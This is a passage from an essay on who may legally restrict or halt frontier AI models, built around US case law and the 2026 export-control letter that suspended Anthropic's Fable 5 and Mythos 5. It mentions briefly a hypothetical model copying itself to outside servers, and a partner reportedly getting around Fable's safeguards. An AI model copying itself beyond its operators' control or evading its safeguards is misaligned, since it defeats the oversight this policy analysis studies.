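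Open-weight models are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. The *FRONTIER Act* would treat the release of a frontier model's weights as a substantial change when it calls for a new risk assessment, so a developer would have to publish its findings before or when it released the weights. That is a modest burden, and it makes the company look for danger before it makes an irreversible decision. A stricter rule could forbid the release of a model that had shown a specific dangerous ability, but it would keep researchers and small companies from studying and adapting the model. It would also do little good if an equally capable foreign model were already available to download.

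If no such model is available, a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile. Suppose a new American model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model with similar abilities will appear in seven months. Requiring the developer to guard its model until then would give software companies a chance to find and repair the flaws first. Once anyone can download a model with the same ability, the restriction protects almost nobody, and the state should lift it.

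## Who may impose the requirement, and by what procedure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of America's steel mills, because a strike was about to stop production and the army needed steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Without disputing the need for steel, the majority held that the power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or from Congress, and that neither had given it to the president.

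Even if the danger is real, Ardley could supply the proof, and nothing milder would work, the order to Ardley could likewise be illegitimate. It is illegitimate if no legislature gave the office this power, or if the office has the power but officials use it to reward some companies and punish others.

### Five checks

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down an ordinance in Lakewood, Ohio, that required a newspaper to get the mayor's permission before putting a coin-operated box on the pavement. The mayor could attach any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. He had to give a reason for refusing, but it was enough to write that the box was not in the public interest. The majority feared that editors would go easy on the mayor to keep their permits, so it let the newspaper sue without applying for one first. The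 dissenters replied that nobody has a constitutional right to put a box on city property.

An earlier case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), was about delay. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, and was convicted even though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the board had no deadline and the exhibitor had to start any lawsuit. The Court said that a censor must prove its case, must either approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and must get a prompt ruling from a judge.

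With the steel case, these rulings suggest five checks on an official who wants to hold back an AI model.

1. Basis in law: has a legislature given this body this power?
2. Published standards: could Ardley find out in advance what it has to show?
3. Reasons: does a refusal tell Ardley what is wrong, with evidence it can answer?
4. Time limit: does the order lapse, or the application succeed, if officials do nothing?
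5. Review by a court: can a judge examine the decision soon enough to matter?

American law does not always demand all five checks. *Freedman* and *Lakewood* protected expression. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court exempted a permit rule for park events from *Freedman*'s safeguards because the rule applied regardless of what people said there. The Court still required standards clear enough for a court to enforce. If training a model is not speech, the constitutional protection is weaker still. But a legislature has good reason to adopt the checks, because a company that needs an official's goodwill will be afraid to criticise him, whatever product it makes.

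The checks have drawbacks. Publishing a standard makes it easier for a company to do only the bare minimum, and giving reasons for an order about a software flaw might help attackers find it. The office could deal with the second problem by giving its evidence in confidence to Ardley and a judge.

### What Congress would have to authorise

Mark and Scher examined how American courts would treat a requirement that companies get approval before training or releasing a model. If AI counts as speech, they expect courts to require clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and proof from the government that a refusal is justified. They think a rule that doesn't depend on content might not need these safeguards.

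The last safeguard conflicts with the order requiring Ardley to prove safety. A statute could require Ardley to submit evidence and the office to defend any refusal in court. Ardley would then win if the evidence was inconclusive, so the public would be least protected where the danger was hardest to assess. The state could argue against this safeguard by citing *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), in which three justices would have dropped it for business licences. They reasoned that applicants whose livelihood depends on a licence have strong reason to go to court themselves.

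Mark and Scher think only Congress can create such a scheme. They rely mainly on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general phrase in an old statute to push the country's power supply away from coal. The Court applied the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

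Mark and Scher thought no existing statute was adequate. The federal standards institute, NIST, can publish standards for AI but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher concede that this act might let the president make data centres report large training runs, but they see nothing in it that would let him stop a model's release. Nobody challenged Biden's order before President Trump revoked it.

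Justice Kagan criticized the doctrine in her dissent in the coal case, which Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* quotes. She argued that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can respond to problems it could not foresee. AI is an obvious example. But the doctrine leaves Congress plenty of room. The National Constitution Center explains that the Supreme Court still lets Congress delegate power as long as a statute supplies rules and principles to direct its use. Congress could therefore let an agency choose the tests if it said plainly that the agency may hold back a model.

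Speed is a harder problem. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a final review:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days, or about eight months.

That leaves out the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Approval to send companies a standard questionnaire can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. The objection is that outsiders learn about a proposed standard and point out its mistakes through public comment, and a regulator exempt from it could change the pass mark overnight. A legislature could let an urgent standard take effect at once but lapse after six months unless the agency had consulted the public by then.

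Their legal conclusions are open to question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, supervised the project and says the subject lies outside its team's expertise. A revised summary by Mark (2025) in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* adds that the law should define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. This matters because the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure protects people who already have such an interest. A company already selling its model would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for permission to train.

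### The events of summer 2026

Nine months after Mark and Scher wrote that no agency had the power to restrict a model's release, the Commerce Department claimed it.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and help choose those partners (Arnold & Porter 2026, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*). The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"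 for new models (section 3(c), quoted in Ropes & Gray 2026, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*).

Ten days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

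On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after negotiations with the company, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required".

OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limited release. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's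 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

It is hard to tell whether the letter of 12 June passes the first check. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as its legal basis. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation allows a licence requirement where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a company's servers was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to such use.

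The government's best answer is that foreign users could copy the models through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Under the regulations, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public.

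Press reports differ on the reasons given for the restrictions. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Both accounts may be right, since the letter could have named a danger without offering evidence of it.

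The restriction applied "until further notice". Court review was limited because the export control statute exempts the department from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A plaintiff can argue only that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on such grounds on 23 June. The withdrawal a week later may have left the court nothing to decide and the department's claim of power untested.

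| Event | Basis in law | Published standards | Reasons | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June executive order | Hardly needed if voluntary | Left to a later framework | Stated in the order | Up to 30 days' early access | Little to review if voluntary |
| 12 June letter to Anthropic | Disputed | None | A danger named, without evidence | None | Narrow |
| 26 June request to OpenAI | None cited by OpenAI | None | None cited by OpenAI | None; it lasted about 12 days | Probably only if the request was coercive |
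| August framework | The 2 June order | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unclear |

### National security or unofficial licensing?

The administration says it acted to stop a weapon from spreading. According to Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. If he is right, waiting for public consultation would have been reckless, and publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out another argument for the government, that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology.

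Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the procedure before a House committee in July. He testified that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risk and that the law did not require other departments to sign off on it (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying a tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot tell which side was right, because no judge or independent examiner published a finding. Anthropic still said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called two days earlier for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall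 and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The order also singled out a company the administration was already fighting. The Defense Department had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. American law offers a narrow remedy for such treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court held that she could sue if the difference had no rational basis. Anthropic would struggle to show this, because officials could point to the reported flaw in its safeguards.

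Critics from different political camps objected to the switch-off. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need repair, and asks whether Washington may shut down a laboratory's models whenever someone reports one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. CEPA argues that the order hurt people who use such models to defend computers.

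The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the administration now decides in secret which models may be released and who gets them first. Before an election, for example, an official could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. The think tank calls this de facto licensing. It may be worse for a developer such as Ardley than a licensing statute, which would at least specify what to submit and where to appeal.

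Whether the request to OpenAI was voluntary depends on the line between persuasion and coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), New York's insurance regulator had allegedly told insurers that she would overlook their unrelated violations if they stopped working with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the NRA could sue. The Court held that officials may argue for what they want but may not threaten to use their power against someone to suppress speech. It looked at what authority the official had, how she worded her request, whether the listener took it as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

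By those measures the evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed. The government had obvious authority, since it had shut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI plainly did not want to delay. But the public record contains no threat to OpenAI. Kessler came closer to making one in July, when he told the committee that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the voluntary path, and that companies now knew this. A company that delayed a release after hearing that could argue that it had no real choice. It would still have to show that the delay suppressed speech, because *Vullo* is a First Amendment case.

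### Who may halt a model in an emergency

A government needs some way to stop a model that is already doing harm, but proposals differ on who may give the order. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, while a draft law proposed by Anthropic would let only a federal judge do so, at the Commerce Department's request. The Center for American Progress counts the *FRONTIER Act* and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to give emergency powers a proper legal basis. It wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

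An official can act faster than a court, and an hour might matter if Ardley's model began copying itself to outside servers. But federal judges can also act quickly. If the harm is immediate, they can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days. If the decision is left to a minister, a mistaken or spiteful halt can last as long as the minister likes.

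American surveillance law combines the two approaches. In an emergency, the Attorney General may start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model immediately, but the halt would end after a week unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify its order against Anthropic by 19 June, 11 days before it withdrew the order.

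The surveillance court's record is also a reason for caution, since it has refused very few applications. Judges who know little about AI may defer to anyone who mentions national security. But the developer could appear and answer the government's evidence, unlike the target of a wiretap, who does not know about the hearing.

### Private auditors and voluntary promises

A legislature may prefer to leave technical decisions to private experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Every major developer would have to join and fund the new body, which would examine models before release and monitor them afterwards. Its rules would have the force of law, and a government agency could direct or veto its decisions.

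The constitutional objection is that private people would govern their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for the rest. Government supervision can solve the problem if it comes in time. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a brokerage until the government had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would close the business immediately. A private AI regulator that could stop a training run on its own authority would be open to the same challenge.

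The *FRONTIER Act* would keep more control with the state, which would license the assessors. But an assessor that could lose its licence for approving a bad model, and would lose little by rejecting a good one, has a reason to reject in doubtful cases. A developer should therefore get written reasons from the assessor and a quick appeal to a public official, just as it would if the state did the assessment itself.

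Voluntary promises need no statute, but the public cannot rely on a company to keep them when doing so becomes expensive. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a company misled customers about its promises, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception, as it has with broken privacy policies.

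The accord does not bind Ardley, which did not sign it. That could change if officials began to require companies to follow its terms to get a government contract or a quick review. Six large companies and the president would then have set a condition for everyone else without a vote by any legislature.

### When the same permission controls content

A state can also use a permission that it presents as a safety measure to control services that could influence opinion, as China does. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public such a service using generative AI has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not cover AI that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so a training run like Ardley's would not need registration. The system does not shut everyone out, since the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet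 regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 dangers, including discrimination and the theft of trade secrets as well as content that violates "core socialist values". The company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should not answer, and in testing the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must prepare another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. Mark and Scher illustrate the result with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which suggests talking about something else when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

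On the first two checks, China's system does better than the letter to Anthropic, because it has published rules and a numerical pass mark. It does worse on review, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to overrule its censors. Chinese officials regard political instability as a public danger like any other, so they consider it normal to test for it alongside discrimination. The five checks cannot settle whether that purpose is legitimate, because a state can follow a careful procedure for a bad purpose. The purpose must separately pass the first step of the proportionality test.

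An American licensing office could also misuse its power. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. It cites the president's order against "woke AI", though that order covers only models that federal agencies buy. A licensing statute could limit the office to safety grounds and require it to publish every condition it imposes, with only security details removed. If the office then told Ardley to change how its model describes the president, Ardley could challenge the demand in court.
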